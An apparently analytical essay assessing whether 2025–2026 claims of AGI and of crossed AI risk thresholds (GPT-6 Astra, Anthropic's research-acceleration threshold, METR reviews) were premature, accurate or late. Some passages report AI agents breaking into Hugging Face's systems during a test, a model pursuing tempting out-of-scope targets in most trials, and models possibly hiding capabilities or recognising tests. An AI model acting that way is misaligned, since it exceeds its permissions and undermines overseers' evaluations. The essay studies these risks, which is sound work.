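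Brockman's claim is hard to pin down. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold", whether with the previous model, Astra or the next one. That is at least partly a forecast. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he predicts how people will look back on Astra in a couple of years. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, takes this as a claim about history, like dating the smartphone era to a phone that lacked most of today's features. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

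Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reproduces the post in full. In it, Huang also gave the number of Nvidia chips used to train Astra and said that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day.

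Huang had already made this claim in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "We've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). His test then was whether an AI could create a company worth $1 billion. R&D World describes the bar as modest, because Huang had in mind an app that goes viral and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By September he had stopped mentioning the test, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Gil Luria, an analyst, told Roytburg that an AI-built billion-dollar company is "a hypothetical" until somebody sees one.

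### The competing criteria

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing whether a system meets this definition would mean comparing it with people on whole jobs across much of the economy, with little supervision.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult. The three higher levels require a system to reach the 90th percentile, reach the 99th percentile and outperform everyone. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper places the 2023 version of ChatGPT at the emerging level.

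*A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AGI to match a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains taken from research on human IQ tests, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and averages the scores. A system that scores 100 percent has AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57. The method is clear, but an average can hide a serious weakness. A system with perfect marks in nine domains and zero for storing long-term memories would score 90 percent, although a person who could not store long-term memories would be unable to hold most jobs. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give the same system zero. The choice of average affects GPT-5's score because its worst deficits were in long-term memory storage.

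François Chollet's criterion, which lies behind the ARC-AGI tests, is how efficiently a system learns skills that it was not prepared for.

The most concrete list comes from a bet. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, named ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The tasks fall into three groups:

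- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel equally well; write short biographies and obituaries without making anything up; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The very best:** write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

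Only six tasks are in the first two groups, so a system needs at least two from the last group to reach eight. Hardly anybody could do that. Very few well-educated adults can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, though Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the well-educated-adult standard tangible. Passing would be excellent evidence of general intelligence, but failing would be weak evidence against it, since nearly every human would fail too. Brundage nevertheless staked $20,000 to win $2,000, so he would need at least a 91 percent chance of success by the end of 2027 to break even on average.

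### Astra against the criteria

The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with many of the proposed tests of AGI. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Its only evidence on the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to produce something its designers cannot explain, came from earlier GPT models.

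The marks below combine its evidence with results described earlier.

| Criterion | Evidence about Astra | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Strong on many office tasks, but unreliable on long ones | Not met |
| "Emerging": at least matches an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks | ChatGPT was already at this level in 2023 | Met |
| "Competent": matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | High scores in several fields, but no comparison across most of them | Untested |
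| Matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | Untested |
| Learns new skills as efficiently as people | Beat the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Met in these games, untested elsewhere |
| Passes for a person in conversation | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed short versions | Untested |
| Does eight of the Marcus–Brundage tasks | Marcus knew of no AI that had done any | Not met |

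The first mark is a judgement, and some results point the other way. GPT-5.4 had already beaten or tied with professionals in most of the GDPval comparisons, though those tasks were short. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent. Most jobs require people to be right much more often than that. The AGI Society also lists scores of 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. These are impressive for a machine working by itself, but neither shows that it outperforms people.

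The last mark is based on a launch-day statement by Marcus, one party to the bet, who qualified it with "AFAIK" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The bet's judges have not ruled. Astra looks close to doing some of the tasks. Its skill at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that it can do the video game task, although those games are much simpler than commercial ones. It also helped translate OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, which is strong evidence that it can do the proof task. The bet suggests testing that task on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

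The Navier–Stokes result might qualify as a Nobel-calibre discovery. But a stronger internal model found the proof, and the AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with what another did. The cost may also be a problem, because Marcus and Brundage suggested a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, and the Navier–Stokes search would have cost a customer far more than that.

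Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of their bet because they did not want it to depend on progress in hardware. Other proposals include such tasks. In the coffee test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Anyone who regards physical ability as part of general intelligence will need evidence about robots, which Astra's launch results did not include.

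### Yes, no, or no answer

The best argument for accepting a declaration of general intelligence is that most objections would also disqualify people. Nobody is competent at everything, and a standard that nearly every adult fails cannot be a test of human-level intelligence. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, says that Astra has reached "competent" AGI, the first of Forrester's four stages. In Forrester's favour, it had published its definition 13 months earlier, so it could not have adjusted the definition to fit the model.

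The reply is that a person who lacks a skill can usually learn it and keep it. Huxiu objects that Astra invents useful notation while working on a puzzle and then discards it, so nothing builds up from one task to the next. Stratechery's interviewer put a similar point to Brockman, who answered that it makes no difference whether a system stores what it learns in its network or in written notes. He seems right if the notes work, since people use notebooks too. Brockman also said that this approach had gone further than anyone could reasonably have expected. It would take experiments longer than a few hours of games to find out whether notes can support years of learning in a job.

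Those who answer "no" can point to reliability. A project of ten tasks, each with an 80 percent chance of success, would succeed without error only 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰) if failures were independent and nobody corrected them. Marcus expects models like Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have many more problems with open-ended work. This fits the evidence so far, which comes mostly from mathematics, code and games. But reliability has been rising quickly, and people also make mistakes and get colleagues to catch them. A critic should therefore say in advance what success rate would be enough.

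Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, also says no, and proposes watching real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise them by about a point. Roytburg reports that Astra's release hardly moved them. This measure is useful because investors lose money if they are wrong, but it tracks the effect they expect AI to have on growth. A machine could be generally intelligent and still be too expensive or too tightly regulated to change growth much.

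Others think the question has no answer. Siegler calls AGI a marketing term, and Brockman himself described it as a "gray, fuzzy thing". People who use the term differently will keep disagreeing whatever machines can do, and the AI effect gives some of them a reason to move the threshold each time a machine reaches it. The continuing dispute is therefore not evidence that the threshold remains uncrossed, although Huxiu argues that a real crossing would have ended it.

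Some versions of the question can be answered without a shared definition. Huang's announcement of September 2026 was nearly three years late by DeepMind's lowest level but premature by OpenAI's charter. A declaration that names no criterion can be late or premature depending on the definition used, so it can't be resolved if taken literally. For the broad reading, the fairest substitute for a named criterion is a definition that the speaker or the speaker's company had already published, because neither the critics nor the scorer chose it.

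| Announcement | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, November 1957 | A program found a new proof: late by about a year | Machines think: unresolvable |
| *Sparks of AGI*, March 2023 | GPT-4 copes with problems from many fields: late by about 7 months, with low confidence | GPT-4 is an early AGI: unresolvable |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, October 2023 | Models do many tasks that nobody trained them for: late by at least 7 months | AGI is here: unresolvable |
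| *Nature* commentary, February 2026 | Models pass a Turing test and excel in expert contests: late by about 7 months | AI has human-level intelligence: unresolvable |
| Huang, March 2026 | An AI can build a billion-dollar company: premature, with no crossing date | AGI is here: unresolvable |
| Brockman, September 2026 | We are in the "AGI era": unresolvable | Astra meets OpenAI's charter: premature, with low confidence |
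| Huang, September 2026 | "AGI has arrived": unresolvable | Astra meets Huang's March test: premature, with low confidence |

The lag for *Sparks of AGI* is based on Brockman's recollection that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and that its range was obvious within a week. These papers and essays mostly described abilities that models had already had for some time, and their readers were arguing about what to call those abilities.

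### When money depended on the word

For several years, the definition of AGI also had commercial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI stated on its website that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licence covered only the technology developed before then. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle such a dispute.

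On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 and would now include models developed after AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI independently, which its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, later called crucial (Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Insists He’s Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*).

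The panel solved the problem of OpenAI judging its own claim. But the announcement did not say what test the experts would apply, so they would have had to choose between criteria like everyone else, with a large amount of revenue depending on their choice. The companies seem to have seen this difficulty, since two of the new terms already included calendar dates.

The two companies revised their agreement again on April 27, 2026, six months after creating the panel. Huxiu reports that they replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term. They did this even though they had expert lawyers, full access to the models and good reason to find a workable definition.

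A little over four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era and said at the same briefing that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. The timing may be a coincidence. Astra was a large advance, and OpenAI might have said the same under the old terms, since it had never used the clause when a declaration could have saved it money. But under those terms, a loose remark by its president could have started a legal dispute with its biggest partner. By September 2026 the remark carried no such risk, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI believed about its model.

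## How developers have declared their own risk thresholds crossed

OpenAI and Microsoft no longer use AGI as a trigger in their contract, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers still promise to take specific precautions once a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one.

### How a safety framework works

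A safety framework is a developer's published plan for managing severe risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework.

A framework begins by naming a dangerous capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company tests new models for signs of this ability, and its leaders decide whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the model needs a specified set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous help, and security controls that make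 it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

OpenAI has two risk levels for each danger, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development because it could do serious harm before any customer uses it.

The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is by someone who helped devise these policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. It explains that one original goal was to get companies to build better protections in time. A company has a strong reason to do that if it has publicly said it can't safely train a more capable model without them.

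Most of the announcers in earlier sections gained something by overstating what AI could do. A developer that declares a risk threshold crossed has to spend time and money on safeguards, some of which annoy its customers. But it also advertises how capable its model is, which weakens its incentive to keep quiet.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

To show that a model has a dangerous capability, a developer needs a test so close to the real danger that only a dangerous model could pass it. Ruling the capability out takes an easier test, one that any dangerous model would pass, and the model has to fail it despite serious efforts to help it succeed. Many models pass the easier test but have not been shown to be able to do the dangerous task itself, so their developers can say only that they cannot rule the capability out.

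Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model did not need even stronger ones.

Ruling a capability out becomes harder as models improve, because they start to pass the tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on what the model could do. METR could not set a limit, because Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried had solved. METR still judged, reasonably but without a test result to establish it, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model seemed in line with earlier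 trends and partly because of information from Anthropic.

In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

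### Biological weapons and the declarations of 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

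Part of the evidence was a small trial that Anthropic described in Opus 4's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. People with basic technical backgrounds wrote plans for a simulated biological threat, and graders scored the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25 percent, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. According to the system card, scores at least 5 times as high would mean significant additional risk, and scores up to 2.8 times as high would be acceptable. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but too close to the limit for a small trial to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. With Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, scores were only about 1.7 times as high, and Anthropic left that model on ordinary safeguards. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying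 it out in a laboratory, so the trial could not show how many participants would have succeeded in practice.

Anthropic said that acting early would simplify the release and let it improve the safeguards through experience. But eight days before the announcement, it had also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

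On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as having reached the High level for biology, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this and was acting as a precaution. The company's tests mostly measured biological knowledge and the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work, and did not measure whether novices achieved more with the agent's help.

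The timing is a little less clear for OpenAI than for Anthropic. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices in this way, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that by June the company was publicly preparing for models to reach the High level. If "on the cusp" meant that OpenAI already couldn't rule the capability out, its July declaration was nearly five months late. But OpenAI had concluded at the time that those earlier models were below the threshold, so "accurate" is the better verdict.

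The best later evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted harmless substitutes for dangerous laboratory tasks, with or without help from mid-2025 language models. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of those who had only the internet. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by 1.4, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

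This result suggests that the two models helped novices less than the scores for written plans implied, but it does not show that the declarations were wrong. The range includes a doubling of success, so the question remains open, as both companies had said it was. Anthropic's limits of 2.8-fold and fivefold were for scores on written plans and can't fairly be applied to laboratory work, while OpenAI's threshold is worded in terms of "meaningful" help. The broad claim that these models could help novices make weapons therefore can't be resolved, because there is no clear standard for judging it. *AI and Biological Risk* dates that ability to late 2025, which would make both declarations a few months early, but this date is a forecaster's estimate, not a test result.

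A correct declaration doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report.

### The two-step declaration for Astra

On August 7, 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of testing. Earlier models had reached only the High level.

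A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also at that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet the threshold, the first time OpenAI had put any model at this level. OpenAI had obtained better evidence in the meantime. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but its training data might have included the answers, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests,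 it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

These tests are much closer to the real danger than the biological tests of 2025, because Astra was attacking real software. But they don't fully match OpenAI's definition of the threshold, which requires "many" systems, while the published examples cover a few. OpenAI also paraphrased "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which would allow some human help. OpenAI may have unpublished results that meet the full definition, so its finding is probably right, but outsiders can't confirm it from the published examples.

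OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards during the 25 days between the announcements. On August 7 it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and it extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. By September it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

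Some of the delay stemmed instead from an earlier test in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. It held back a larger training run for future versions until August 28. It also built a test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol went after them in 56 percent of trials when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

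OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical rating at launch. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) said the rating meant that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk". But the threshold is about what Astra can do with the right tools and access. The risk the model poses also depends on its safeguards, which OpenAI considered sufficient for release.

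The August notice was accurate because OpenAI's evidence left the question open, and the company took only a day to disclose this. Anyone who took the notice as confirmation that Astra had Critical capabilities was at most 25 days early. Publishing the notice before reaching a finding gave the public and other security teams some warning, which was OpenAI's stated reason for doing so.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

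Anthropic has a further threshold for AI that speeds up AI research itself, because faster progress could bring all the other dangers sooner. The company reworded this threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. There are now two ways to meet it. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

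- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The new rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

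Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples its computing power each year and makes its methods three times as efficient, which together give a 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement. At double the rate, it would improve 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

Doubling researchers' productivity would fall far short of the threshold. If computing power still only triples in that example, methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also accounts for the computing power researchers need for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, a threefold speedup in discoveries requires 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times as much labour at first, and perhaps 10 times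 after several months, because the easier ideas run out.

#### The August report and METR's reading

In August Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to July 15. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI explained the speedup of 2025, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

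METR had access to the private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

From the private report's figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of exactly 2. Describing 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2" is correct but makes the margin sound comfortable. METR suggested "roughly two", which would have been more informative.

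METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, which is compatible with a crossing being plausible.

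#### How fast Anthropic was moving by October

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main public measure, a score that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase, but was very unsure.

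Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In support, Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster, close to the tenfold figure from the labour calculation. The staff figure came from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

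The choice of baseline is a better reason for doubt. METR compared the new pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, and noted that Anthropic had made relatively slow progress for part of it. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling of the fastest sustained rate, so a pace twice the average for that period could fall well short of the threshold.

#### The filings of November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph in Anthropic's filings. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

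On November 10 Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, said that Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

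Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had reason to be careful in a prospectus, because investors can sue over undisclosed risks. It also stood to gain, because investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding up. These motives make it hard to treat the filing as evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believed.

#### Scoring the determination

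This case is unusual because the threshold depends on a forecast. A forecast is not normally an announcement, but Anthropic announced that its current expectations met a condition it had already written down. On the narrow reading, the question is when Anthropic first had good reason to expect a doubling. If the July models had already met the condition by July 15, the determination was late, with a lag of 3 months and 26 days. If Anthropic met the condition on or after August 10, the determination was accurate. "Accurate" is more likely, with low confidence, because most of the researchers doubted a July crossing.

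The August report did not announce a crossing, so it gets no verdict of its own. But if the company's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, the report was a miss, meaning that the company gave no signal that they had.

On the broad reading, the claim is that AI had already doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress by November. This cannot be resolved, because the policy does not say which measure of "aggregate capabilities" to use or which period sets the baseline. Reasonable choices put the speedup both above and below a factor of two, and METR found that most of its alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

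| Announcement | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the biological and chemical threshold: accurate | Helps novices make such weapons: unresolvable |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI could not rule out the High level for biology: accurate | Helps novices create biological threats: unresolvable |
| Astra, August 7, 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level: accurate | Astra has Critical capabilities: premature by at most 25 days |
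| Astra, September 1, 2026 | Found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software: accurate | Meets the full Critical definition: accurate, with low confidence |
| Anthropic's acceleration, November 10, 2026 | Anthropic expects AI to double the pace of progress: accurate, with low confidence | AI has already doubled it: unresolvable |

### Why verdicts drift towards late or unresolvable

A developer that measures its pace of research from finished models will detect a change late. Suppose its pace doubles on January 1 and it finishes a model at the end of every fourth month. The April model will look unusually good, but one good model could be luck. If the developer waits for the August and December models to confirm the trend, it will announce the change a year after it happened. Anthropic described much of its evidence as coming from "lagging indicators", and the delay is the best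 argument for counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

The public sees the trend even later, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how published estimates of Anthropic's speedup rose within a few weeks. Anthropic gave at least 1.5 in one system card and about 1.7 in a later one, and METR's estimate reached 1.9 once it included unreleased models.

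Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's best performance, also delays declarations. A model that could cross a threshold with better tools or more attempts will appear to be below it, and the developer may not find out until somebody tests it properly. For example, a change of harness raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35 points. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

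Outside reviewers may have too little access to catch what a developer has missed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part of the August report about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

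Redaction makes verdicts more likely to be "unresolvable" because outsiders can't repeat the reasoning. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because the threshold exists due to the danger of faster AI research, and publishing ways to speed up that research would undermine it. The reason is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged both the commercial sensitivity and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

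The missing evidence matters most when a verdict depends on expectations. Anthropic's forecasts for its future models were among the redacted material, and Anthropic did not say in its November filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the forecasts and could at least judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed. Everyone else has to rely on METR "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself put it.

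A threshold can also change before anyone has settled whether a model crossed it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Not every version changed the thresholds, but the threshold for faster research has changed a good deal. In October 2024 it had a fixed baseline. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which combines hardware and better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so doubling that pace meant growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year. In March 2025 Anthropic separated this threshold from another, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. By July 2026 Anthropic had removed the fixed figures, and the baseline depended on the company's own record of its progress.

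The July version applies to the November 2026 determination. But it took effect only a week before the cut-off date for the August report, so people outside the company had little chance to question the new wording before Anthropic applied it. Rewording also makes verdicts from different years hard to compare, because the same pace of progress might meet one version but not another.

Anthropic gives two reasons for making its policy more flexible. It cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and promising to stop even if others continue could let the least careful developers set the pace of AI development. Since February 2026 it has therefore separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. GovAI thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about such limits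 than to leave promises in its policy that it won't honour, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

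## How often the announcements were premature, accurate or late

Of the 32 announcements in the table below, 28 were accurate on the narrow reading, about what the machine had done. Only four were accurate on the broad reading, about what people concluded from it, and those conclusions were usually premature.

The table gives the criterion, crossing date and lag for the broad reading. A negative lag means the announcement came before the crossing.

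The Perceptron announcement needs separate verdicts for its narrow and broad readings. The program did learn to sort cards, so the narrow claim was accurate unless the program had already done this before April 1958. The broad claim can be judged by a criterion in the Navy's newsletter, that a machine identify its surroundings without human training. The 1958 system could not do that, and the criterion is too vague to date the first machine that could.

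| Announcement | Date | Narrow verdict | Broad criterion | Crossing date | Lag | Broad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM | Jan 1954 | Accurate | Usable translation of unprepared Russian science | 1990s–2019 | −40 to −65 years | Premature |
| Simon and Newell | Nov 1957 | Late (about 1 year) | Machines think | None | None | Unresolvable |
| Perceptron | Jul 1958 | Accurate | Identifies its surroundings untrained | Not dated | Unknown | Premature |
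| Samuel's checkers program | 1962 | Accurate | Plays like a top master | 1990 | −28 years | Premature |
| PARRY | 1972 | Accurate | Passes Turing's test | Mar 2025 | −53 years | Premature |
| BKG 9.8 | Jul 1979 | Accurate | Better at backgammon than the champion | 1993–1999 | −14 to −20 years | Premature |
| Robbins conjecture | 1996 | Accurate | Finds the ideas for important proofs | May 2026 | −29 years | Premature |
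| Deep Blue | May 1997 | Accurate | Computers outplay the best humans | 2005–2006 | −8 to −10 years | Premature |
| Eugene Goostman | Jun 2014 | Accurate | Passes Turing's test | Mar 2025 | −11 years | Premature |
| ImageNet | Feb 2015 | Accurate | Classifies photos as well as the best trained people | 2022 | −7 years | Premature |
| Claudico | Spring 2015 | Accurate | Equals top poker professionals | Jan 2017 | −21 months | Premature |
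| AlphaGo and Fan Hui | Jan 2016 | Late (3 months, 18 days) | Can beat the world's best | Mar 2016 | −7 weeks | Premature |
| AlphaGo and Lee Sedol | Mar 2016 | Accurate | Stronger than any human | Jan 2017 | −10 months | Premature |
| Switchboard | Oct 2016 | Accurate | Transcribes as well as careful professionals | Aug 2017 or later | −10 months or more | Premature |
| Libratus | Jan 2017 | Accurate | Has mastered poker | 2019 | −2½ years | Premature |
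| SQuAD | Jan 2018 | Accurate | Reads as well as people | Mar 2019 or later | −14 months or more | Premature |
| Chinese–English news | Mar 2018 | Accurate | Translates as well as professionals | 2019 or later | −1 to over −8 years | Premature |
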